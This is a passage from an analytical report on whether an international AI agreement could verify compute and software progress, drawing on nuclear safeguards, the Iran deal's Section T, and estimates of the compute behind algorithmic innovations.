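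Nuclear safeguards cover some research. Article 2 of the Model Additional Protocol requires a state to describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and say where it takes place, even if the research uses no nuclear material. This applies to work that the government funds, authorises or controls, such as the development of a new enrichment process. The definitions exclude theoretical and basic scientific research. They also list the stages of the fuel cycle, from processing uranium to handling waste, and weapons design is not among them. A state therefore doesn't have to declare computer simulations of a weapon's implosion under that article.

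The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), went further. Section T of the deal's first annex lists activities that could help Iran design a nuclear explosive. The first item bans "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Other items cover equipment, such as detonation systems and very fast cameras for filming explosions, which Iran may use if a joint commission approves the use and it is monitored. The ban on computer models has no such exception, and the section doesn't specify how to check compliance with it.

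Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, told Reuters in September 2017 that the agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited. He said Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but he could see no such promise in this section.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* later accused Iran of doing relevant computer modelling after the deal took effect in 2016. The institute, a Washington group that follows Iran's programme closely, describes such modelling as "easily disguised" with cover stories that outsiders often struggle to assess. If so, outsiders would also struggle to assess the institute's accusation or an Iranian denial. A ban on particular calculations may still be worth having, because if a defector or an intercepted document reveals a violation, the other parties don't have to argue about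 whether the work was allowed. But that discovery would come from intelligence work, since inspectors' swipe samples can't detect calculations.

Governments have also tried to control nuclear knowledge by restricting who can study it. One American sanction, which Resolution 2231 lists for removal, kept Iranian citizens out of university courses leading to careers in nuclear science, nuclear engineering or energy. Such a measure can slow a country's training of new specialists, but it doesn't affect those the country already has.

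Force has the same limitation. After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, told CBS News that Iran's knowledge and industrial capacity could not be undone. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) states that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce the country into negotiating its programme away, have not succeeded so far. This is only weak evidence that knowledge survives force, because a bombing campaign can also fail by missing its targets. Grossi's point doesn't depend on the bombs' accuracy, though, because a state whose engineers survive can rebuild without repeating the research.

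So the nuclear regime never solved the problem of detecting knowledge, and it works, as far as it does, because it doesn't need to. In its conversion times, the agency already assumes that a state knows how to build a bomb, but even a state with excellent simulations can't build one without fissile material. If that material were as common as sand, the same inspectors with the same budget would be nearly useless.

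### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

An AI agreement could copy this approach if some input to AI were as hard to do without and as easy to find as plutonium. Methods are neither scarce nor visible, and much of the training text is public. Skilled people are scarce, but they are hard to count and can learn from one another. Computing power is the remaining candidate for inspectors to track.

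Chips share several of the properties that make plutonium a good material to control. Very few factories can make advanced chips, and those factories need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could monitor the factories much as they monitor chokepoints in the nuclear fuel cycle under the Additional Protocol. Daley describes data centres and their power sources as visible infrastructure, and suggests that an agreement could require their owners to produce logs of how they used the chips.

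A training run's power use roughly indicates how visible it is. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that including its share of servers and cooling. The $10^{25}$ FLOP run from the earlier example, on 3,000 chips for three months, would need about 4 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts. A cluster that large would be very difficult to hide from a grid operator or a satellite. The 3,000-chip run uses about as much power as an ordinary industrial site, so an inspector would need some other reason to look at it.

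In some ways, though, chips are more like the machines that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a chip that has finished one training run can start another the next day. A hidden stock of chips can therefore keep producing new models, so it makes sense to limit chips multiplied by time. Because a finished model's weights are easy to copy, counting chips limits who can train a model much more than it limits who can have one.

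### A significant quantity that shrinks

The comparison fails most seriously on the size of the threshold. Physics fixes roughly how much fissile material a bomb of a given design needs, because below a certain amount too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Later designs needed less, but public estimates suggest that decades of work by the richest weapons laboratories reduced the amount only by a factor of a few. That is why the agency can still use 8 kg as its threshold for plutonium after almost fifty years.

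Software progress, by contrast, keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that it does so by a factor of three a year. After five years the reduction is

$$3^5 = 243.$$

The model that once took 3,000 chips for three months would then take about 12 chips, drawing about 17 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. If plutonium behaved the same way, the significant quantity would have dropped from 8 kg to 33 grams in those five years. Inspectors could hardly detect a loss that small with a material balance, since even the small fuel plant in the earlier example has a normal error of 1.5 kg.

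This calculation may overstate the problem. It applies the gains in full to small clusters, but some innovations help only at large scale. It also covers only a fixed level of capability, while a government may worry most about models more capable than any that exist. Those might need far more chips than anyone could hide, at least for a while. A limit on chips would then delay such models, but the length of the delay depends on the speed of software progress, which is difficult to estimate.

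Producing nuclear material has also become more efficient, though the amount a bomb requires has not fallen in a similar way. Early American plants enriched uranium by pushing it through porous barriers as a gas. Spinning it in centrifuges takes about a fiftieth of the electricity, so a state can now enrich uranium in a much smaller building that is much harder to spot. This change made the inspectors' job considerably harder and is probably the best nuclear parallel to software progress. But centrifuges have unusual parts, and the Additional Protocol requires states to report trade in such equipment, whereas a developer can adopt a better training recipe without any equipment being delivered.

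### What critics of the analogy get right

Some nuclear specialists think the AI debate draws too heavily on their field. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda warns that "fissile material is not compute". He argues that physicists could largely work out in advance what a significant quantity was, but nobody can similarly calculate how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and design also matter a great deal. Even if software progress stopped and the threshold no longer shrank, governments would have to choose a limit without the physics that gave the IAEA a starting point. They could base it on tests of existing models, but those tests are a poor guide to models nobody has trained yet.

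Panda adds that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms design, make and distribute most of the world's computing power. Firms keep invoices and answer to courts, which could make their chips easier to trace than a military stockpile. But they also have many more customers than a plutonium plant, nearly all of them legitimate, which may make the chips harder to count.

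Panda and Christopher LaRoche developed the critique in a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes their argument that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. This seems right, and it means the IAEA has no procedure for such a release that AI inspectors could borrow. Public release also limits what counting chips can achieve, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training.

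AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology to be governed the same way. That is a good reason not to expect states to give up AI as they gave up the bomb, but a less convincing reason not to borrow particular techniques. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to them in return for inspections. Seals and inventory checks work regardless of how many uses the contents have, although they get more expensive as the number of sites grows.

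In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) is more hopeful about verification. The article distinguishes two activities that AI writers often conflate. The IAEA checks inside a country that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring.

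The United States and China have never accepted full IAEA safeguards on themselves. They are two of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in those five the agency checks only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An "IAEA for AI" that covered every large data centre in both countries would therefore require them to accept inspections of a scope they have refused in the nuclear field. An agreement between the two would probably look more like a missile treaty, with negotiated limits and inspections of each other's sites.

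Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology has limited it too. The dispute over three or seven inspections fits that view, and it is plausible for chips, which governments could count if they agreed to let inspectors in. For training methods, a technical obstacle would remain even if governments agreed. Inspectors could enter the laboratory, interview the staff and read their code, but they would have no measurement to show whether the staff had left anything out.

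LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building an international framework, as it was with nuclear weapons. For software progress, one practical argument for their view is that a government can require its own companies to keep research records and can question their employees under oath, which a foreign inspector normally can't do. But another country would then have to trust that government's word about what it had found.

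## Records of past discoveries: how little hardware they needed

An inspector who can't find a training method might still notice the experiments that led to it, if those experiments used enough chips. Researchers usually describe their experiments when they publish, so we can estimate how much hardware it took to discover a published method.

### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open-weight models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open-weight models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

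For each innovation, Barnett made two estimates from the original paper. One is the total number of operations, which Barnett mostly calculated by adding the training compute of every model the researchers trained for the paper. The other is hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform at their peak. Barnett estimated capacity separately because some methods need many chips for only a few minutes.

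The table shows six of the 36. The times assume that an H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ (400 trillion) operations per second, about 40% of its peak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 380 to 430 trillion per chip in its largest run.

| Innovation | FLOP in the experiments | Time on one H100 | Researchers' hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 28 hours | 0.08 |
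| Root mean square normalisation (2019) | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 4 days | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (2022), a faster way to run the transformer's central step | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 18 days | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size (2022) | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | 8 years | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024), training a model to guess several tokens ahead | $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ | 31 years | unknown |
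| PTD-P (2021), a way to spread training over many chips | negligible | – | 480 |

Nine of the 36 innovations, including PTD-P, took a negligible number of operations. Nearly all of them rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so the researchers didn't need to train a model to check whether quality suffered. They could run a few steps and time them. Five of the nine still used more hardware than eight H100s provide, because a method for coordinating hundreds of chips is hard to test on one.

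Barnett's main finding is that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, the number in one of Meta's training servers. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Barnett's appendix gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those fit within eight H100s. Of the 13 with no hardware listed, ten took at least $10^{22}$ FLOP, which would take an eight-H100 server more than a month, so the researchers probably used something larger. If the remaining three did fit on one server, the total is 17 out of 36, and "about half" is still fair.

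### A day on one chip

The transformer is the most influential innovation in the catalogue and one of the cheapest. The researchers used a single machine with eight P100 chips, an Nvidia model from 2016. One H100 could repeat all their published experiments in

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}}{4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^5\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}.$$

At 700 watts, the chip would use about 19 kilowatt-hours. The next table compares this with a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on the same assumptions. It multiplies the chips' power by 2.44 to estimate the whole facility's power. Epoch AI calculated this factor for newer Nvidia systems at peak load, and the true factor for H100s may be closer to 2.

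| | Transformer experiments | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Chips | 1 | 30,000 |
| Duration | 28 hours | 96 days |
| Power, chips only | 0.7 kilowatts | 21 megawatts |
| Power, whole facility | 1.7 kilowatts | 51 megawatts |
| Energy, chips only | 19 kilowatt-hours | 49 million kilowatt-hours |

Only the large run would show in satellite images or power records. It needs a purpose-built site that draws as much electricity as about 40,000 American homes, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Outsiders already find such sites. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, as part of its evidence when it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The transformer experiments would draw about as much power as a hair dryer,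 which a utility could not distinguish from the rest of an office's electricity use.

Most innovations in the catalogue fall between these cases, but much closer to the transformer. Multi-token prediction took the most operations of any innovation in the catalogue, and 1,000 H100s could do that work in 11 days while drawing under 2 megawatts. The large run takes 260 times as many operations.

### What the papers leave out

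Barnett counts only published successes. Researchers rarely write up failed ideas, and they often try several versions before running the experiments that appear in a paper. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The same discoveries might have been possible with less compute than these figures, since someone short of chips could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

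The estimates also leave out the earlier work each innovation built on, and often the later work that showed it still helped at larger scale.

Some kinds of innovation are missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can afford the largest experiments, don't publish most of what they discover. Barnett also excluded post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. In 2025 Barnett thought post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining, but warned that this might not last.

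Most of these omissions make discovery seem to need less hardware than it does, and so seem harder to detect than it is. They matter less for a covert project testing one promising idea than for one running a whole research programme.

### Rising requirements

Discoveries have also been using more computation. Leaving out the negligible cases, Barnett finds that the operations used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

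If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s and, again leaving out the negligible cases, $10^{24}$ FLOP. A thousand H100s would take 29 days to do that many operations and would draw about 1.7 megawatts. The site still wouldn't stand out from the air, but the team would have to buy or rent a thousand chips, and an inspector with a good register of chips could find them and ask what the owner was doing with them. Half of the innovations, though, would need less than the median.

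The projection also estimates how much computation researchers will use, which may be far more than they need. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more operations, but we would expect that even if their ideas didn't require the extra computation.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that finding some improvements still takes little hardware. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes made training 11% faster on a larger but still fairly small model. Critics replied that companies had been automating such searches for years. For an inspector, the technique's novelty matters much less than whether the 20 changes would help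 a frontier model, which Karpathy didn't test.

In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta had AI systems propose changes to a language model with 185 million parameters. They tried each idea on 2% or 5% of the training text, tested the better ones on about 10%, and used the full text only for those that passed. This produced 13 successful designs, and the best raised accuracy by 2.48%. Searches that used the full text every time, with the same total compute, produced no successful designs and a best gain of 0.92%. A complete search took thousands of chip-hours, and one eight-chip server provides almost 6,000 a month. The gains are modest and the model is very small, but the results are evidence that many small experiments can find more improvements than a few large ones can.

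### Advances that need scale

Small experiments are a poor way to find a method that helps only large models. If the most valuable methods are like this, serious research might need clusters that are big enough to detect.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such methods are. They call an advance compute-dependent if its benefit depends on scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They classified seven well-known advances and estimated the compute efficiency gain of each from published results.

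They then tested five of the seven on small copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in two sizes of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps on public web text and calculated the gain from how soon the modified model matched the final error of an unmodified one.

| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
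|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the network for each token) | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
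| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Rotary embeddings, layer normalisation and FlashAttention together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention scores about 1 because it saves time without saving operations. It cut training of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes.

Sanderson and colleagues take the combined gain of 3.5 as confirmation that developers could keep improving their models without more compute. The result does show that some useful advances are visible in experiments that take an afternoon. But the same combination gave a gain of only 1.8 on a model about twice the size, so "independent" seems too strong. The reported gain for sparse attention on the larger model is also inconsistent with the error figures. It is 0.96, yet the model with sparse attention finished with a lower error than the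 unmodified one, which by the study's own definition should mean a gain above 1. Results from two model sizes this close together are also weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

The published results are more informative and suggest that the largest gains come from compute-dependent advances. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) credits such advances with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Josephson concludes that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

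Validating the transformer at large scale took a lot of compute, but developing it took the equivalent of one H100 for 28 hours. The study's estimate of a 20-fold gain comes from those original experiments, in which a small transformer translated English into French as well as an older model that had taken over 20 times the compute to train. So a method can be discovered without an enormous cluster even if it is most useful to people who have one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio, both scale-dependent, could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. By Barnett's estimates, the published experiments behind both would take 1,000 H100s about three days in total.

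Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs now count as frontier-scale. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. The disagreement is important for forecasting AI progress but matters less to an inspector, because even 300 H100s would draw only about half a megawatt.

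Meta's work on Llama 3 gives Davidson some support. To choose the size of a model that would take $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, Meta trained small models with at most $10^{22}$ FLOP each and extrapolated. The same approach gave a prediction of the large model's score on a science test that was only slightly too low. Barnett estimates that all these experiments together took $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or less than 0.2% of the final run. However, Meta was extrapolating the behaviour of a familiar design, which is easier than predicting whether a new one will work.

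### What the leading laboratories spend

If discoveries need so little hardware, the leading developers' budgets are puzzling. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

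| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Share for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

"Everything else" is mostly experiments, but it also includes generating artificial training text and training models that the company never released. The share for experiments alone is lower, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The figures also measure spending, and because chips often sit idle between experiments, research probably accounts for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors.

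These budgets are far larger than anything in Barnett's catalogue, even with generous allowances for error. Barnett's estimates for all 36 innovations add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or roughly a million H100-hours, which would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than 2,000 times as much on R&D compute outside its final training runs.

Failed ideas, unpublished discoveries, post-training and tests at larger scale must account for much of the difference. Epoch AI gives the larger tests as the reason most of the laboratories' compute spending goes to experiments. But a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips will also run experiments that a poorer one would skip. The budgets therefore reflect what laboratories spend on frontier research when compute is plentiful, while the catalogue covers only the successful experiments. A covert project would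 need an amount of compute between the two, but it can't be determined from either source.

Denain and Wu looked for evidence in the differences between the companies. A developer that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show much.

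AI agents may make research easier to detect, because they need chips even when they are only reading code or planning an experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in its research organisation do 3.1 working days of work for every day a person works. By August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay. That would rent about 12 H100s around the clock, though the agents use fewer because the price includes OpenAI's profit. A hidden team of a hundred people working this way might need hundreds of chips to run its agents, even before training any models.

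An inspector could hardly miss research on OpenAI's scale. According to Epoch AI, the company was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to R&D. But the inspector would have trouble telling what the research was about. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute it allotted to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An inspector reading a power meter would have seen very little difference, although the company had just changed a large part of its research programme.

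An inspector could tell that a company like OpenAI was doing research, but would need access to its records or staff to learn what it had found. A small team with one server wouldn't attract attention, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more hardware than that. If inspectors search a country and find no research cluster, that is good evidence that nobody there is running a programme like OpenAI's, but it does very little to rule out that someone is discovering better methods.

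## Statistical estimates: software progress as an unexplained remainder

Nobody directly observes the effect of software discoveries, so an inspector who can't find the discoveries can only estimate it. Researchers can estimate how much compute went into a model and how well the model performs. They attribute the remainder, meaning any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain, to better software. Economists estimate technical progress in the same way, and a known drawback of the method is that every error in measuring the other inputs ends up in the remainder.

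### Subtracting what compute explains

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow asked how much of American growth came from having more machines and more workers. The production formula from the theory section, $Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$, implies that growth rates add up:

$$g_Y = \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L + g_A$$

Suppose output grows by 5% a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1.5%, and $\alpha$ is one third. Capital then accounts for 2 percentage points of growth and labour for 1. The remaining 2 points are $g_A$, now called the Solow residual. Economists often read it as the growth of ideas, but it also includes the contribution of any machines the statisticians overlooked. Moses Abramovitz, who had done a similar calculation a year earlier, called the result a measure of our ignorance.

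Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, liken estimates of algorithmic progress to Solow's residual. A capability score takes the place of output, and training compute takes the place of capital and labour. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do the subtraction with a simple formula:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

Here $S$ is a model's capability score, $C$ its training compute and $b$ the quality of its software. The number $k$ is how much the score rises with compute when the software stays the same. The scores combine results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one point apart on this scale.

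The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, while the compute used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Fivefold growth in compute explains $k \ln 5$ of those points. Dividing the remaining points by $k$ and taking the exponential gives the compute efficiency gain.

To find $k$, Ho and colleagues needed models that share a recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The table shows the subtraction for different values of $k$.

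| Source of $k$ | Points a year from compute | Points left over | Software gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 ($k = 0.20$) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3× |
| Average of the three families ($k = 0.168$) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× |
| Llama 3.1 ($k = 0.12$) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20× |

Ho and colleagues work from individual models instead of overall trends, and get 4, 6 and 20 times a year. The results are this sensitive to $k$ because a lower $k$ both leaves more of the improvement unexplained and makes each unexplained point equivalent to more compute. With statistical error included, their estimates run from 1 to 50 times a year. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

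A fitted model can also go wrong by assuming that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, who made that assumption in an earlier study, calls it clearly false in an essay for Epoch AI. If the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, the model attributes some of the gains from methods to compute, and the remainder is too small. If developers with fewer chips compensate with better methods, the remainder is too large. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of software progress could be as low as one-ninth of the earlier study's estimate.

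### Lines through the cheapest models

In the other method, a researcher picks a capability level, lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to those models' compute and release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. This method needs no formula linking capability to compute.

The drawback is that each line may pass through only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year. That figure is implausible, and Epoch AI doubts that the difference between the two models reflects software progress at all. One developer may have used more compute than it needed.

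*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope across capability levels is 16× per year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher measures how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. This may well be faster than software advances the frontier, because a developer catching up can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a covert project trying to reproduce a known capability.

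### Why the estimates haven't converged

The most quoted figure comes from the earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the study fitted a statistical model to 231 language models. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of about 2 to 6. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6 times a year as the rate.

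In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also estimated progress of about 3-fold a year, but in the cost of running a model. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year. The rate varied widely with quality. On one science benchmark, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

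The two figures of 3 don't independently confirm each other because they measure different things, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks the fall in running costs comes mostly from distilling large models into small ones. A company could do that every year without finding a better way to train the large model.

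Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that software progress across all stages of training was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the 2024 study's figure partly because it includes post-training, which that study left out. But developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so nobody can subtract it properly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, gave the equivalent of ten times more pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run. Some of the remainder is therefore compute that has moved from training to use, if only training compute is counted.

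More recent work hasn't narrowed the range. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on text prediction had fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. They still list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. Tadepalli reviewed the evidence in late October and found that estimates of this growth differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli was asking whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips, and uncertainty about the efficiency rate contributed more to the uncertainty of the answer than all the other inputs combined.

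### Gains that grow with scale

All these rates are calculated as if a software gain were the same for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests that assumption by training the older LSTM design and several versions of the transformer at different scales. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of a 2017 design.

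In these experiments a model's prediction error falls towards a floor of about 1.9, because no model can predict text perfectly. The distance $d$ from that floor shrinks as a power of compute:

$$d_{\text{transformer}} \propto C^{-0.093} \qquad d_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. The gain, which is the ratio of the compute the two designs need to reach the same error, is proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067 - 1}$, or about $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the gain by about 2.4. In the study's current revision, the gain is 7.9 near $10^{15}$ FLOP and 29 at a larger scale, up from 6.3 and 26 in the first version, from November 2025.

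Most of the other innovations it tests shift the curve without making it steeper, and together they give less than a tenfold gain. The large totals come from extrapolating results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. The first version extends the curves to $10^{23}$ FLOP and finds a total gain of more than 20,000 times. The revision stops at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and finds a gain of 3,360 times, or a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the revised total could range from 485 to 35,860.

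I trust the direction of this result much more than the totals. According to the revision, the transformer and Chinchilla's ratio account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that is roughly right, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from developers getting more out of these two old ones as their training runs grew.

The rate of progress even depends on which old method is used for comparison. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and discovers nothing new, its software appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. The growth rate is zero when the comparison is with an ordinary transformer, because the gain stays at a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) disputes that constant, because other studies found that the gain from mixture of experts also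 grows with compute, and one of them estimated a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. A gain that grows with compute would make scale even more important to the estimate.

Forethought also calculates how much efficiency would improve if compute didn't grow. In the first version's figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold as compute actually grew, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from adopting the transformer. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore remain effective for longer than the headline rates imply, at least for pretraining. No comparable measurements exist for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at a task. Forethought thinks gains in reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

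A cap might also keep researchers from discovering some of these methods. The transformer's advantage was visible in small experiments. But according to Forethought, Chinchilla's ratio made almost no difference at $10^{20}$ FLOP and a tenfold difference or more at frontier scale, so a researcher limited to small runs would have had little reason to look for it.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Anson Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Two possible explanations are that the efficiency gains depend on scale and that the training text improved much more than the algorithms did.

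In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, write artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about, and pay specialists for examples. Distillation shows how large the effect can be. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently contributed more, as reinforcement learning has started to work and large laboratories have adopted bigger changes to their models' designs.

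Patel and Han tested the argument by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of data improvements gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of recipe improvements gave 3.7.

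Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But switching to both the newest data and the newest recipe improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the same pattern among changes to model design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from a list of known innovations will therefore tend to exaggerate their combined effect.

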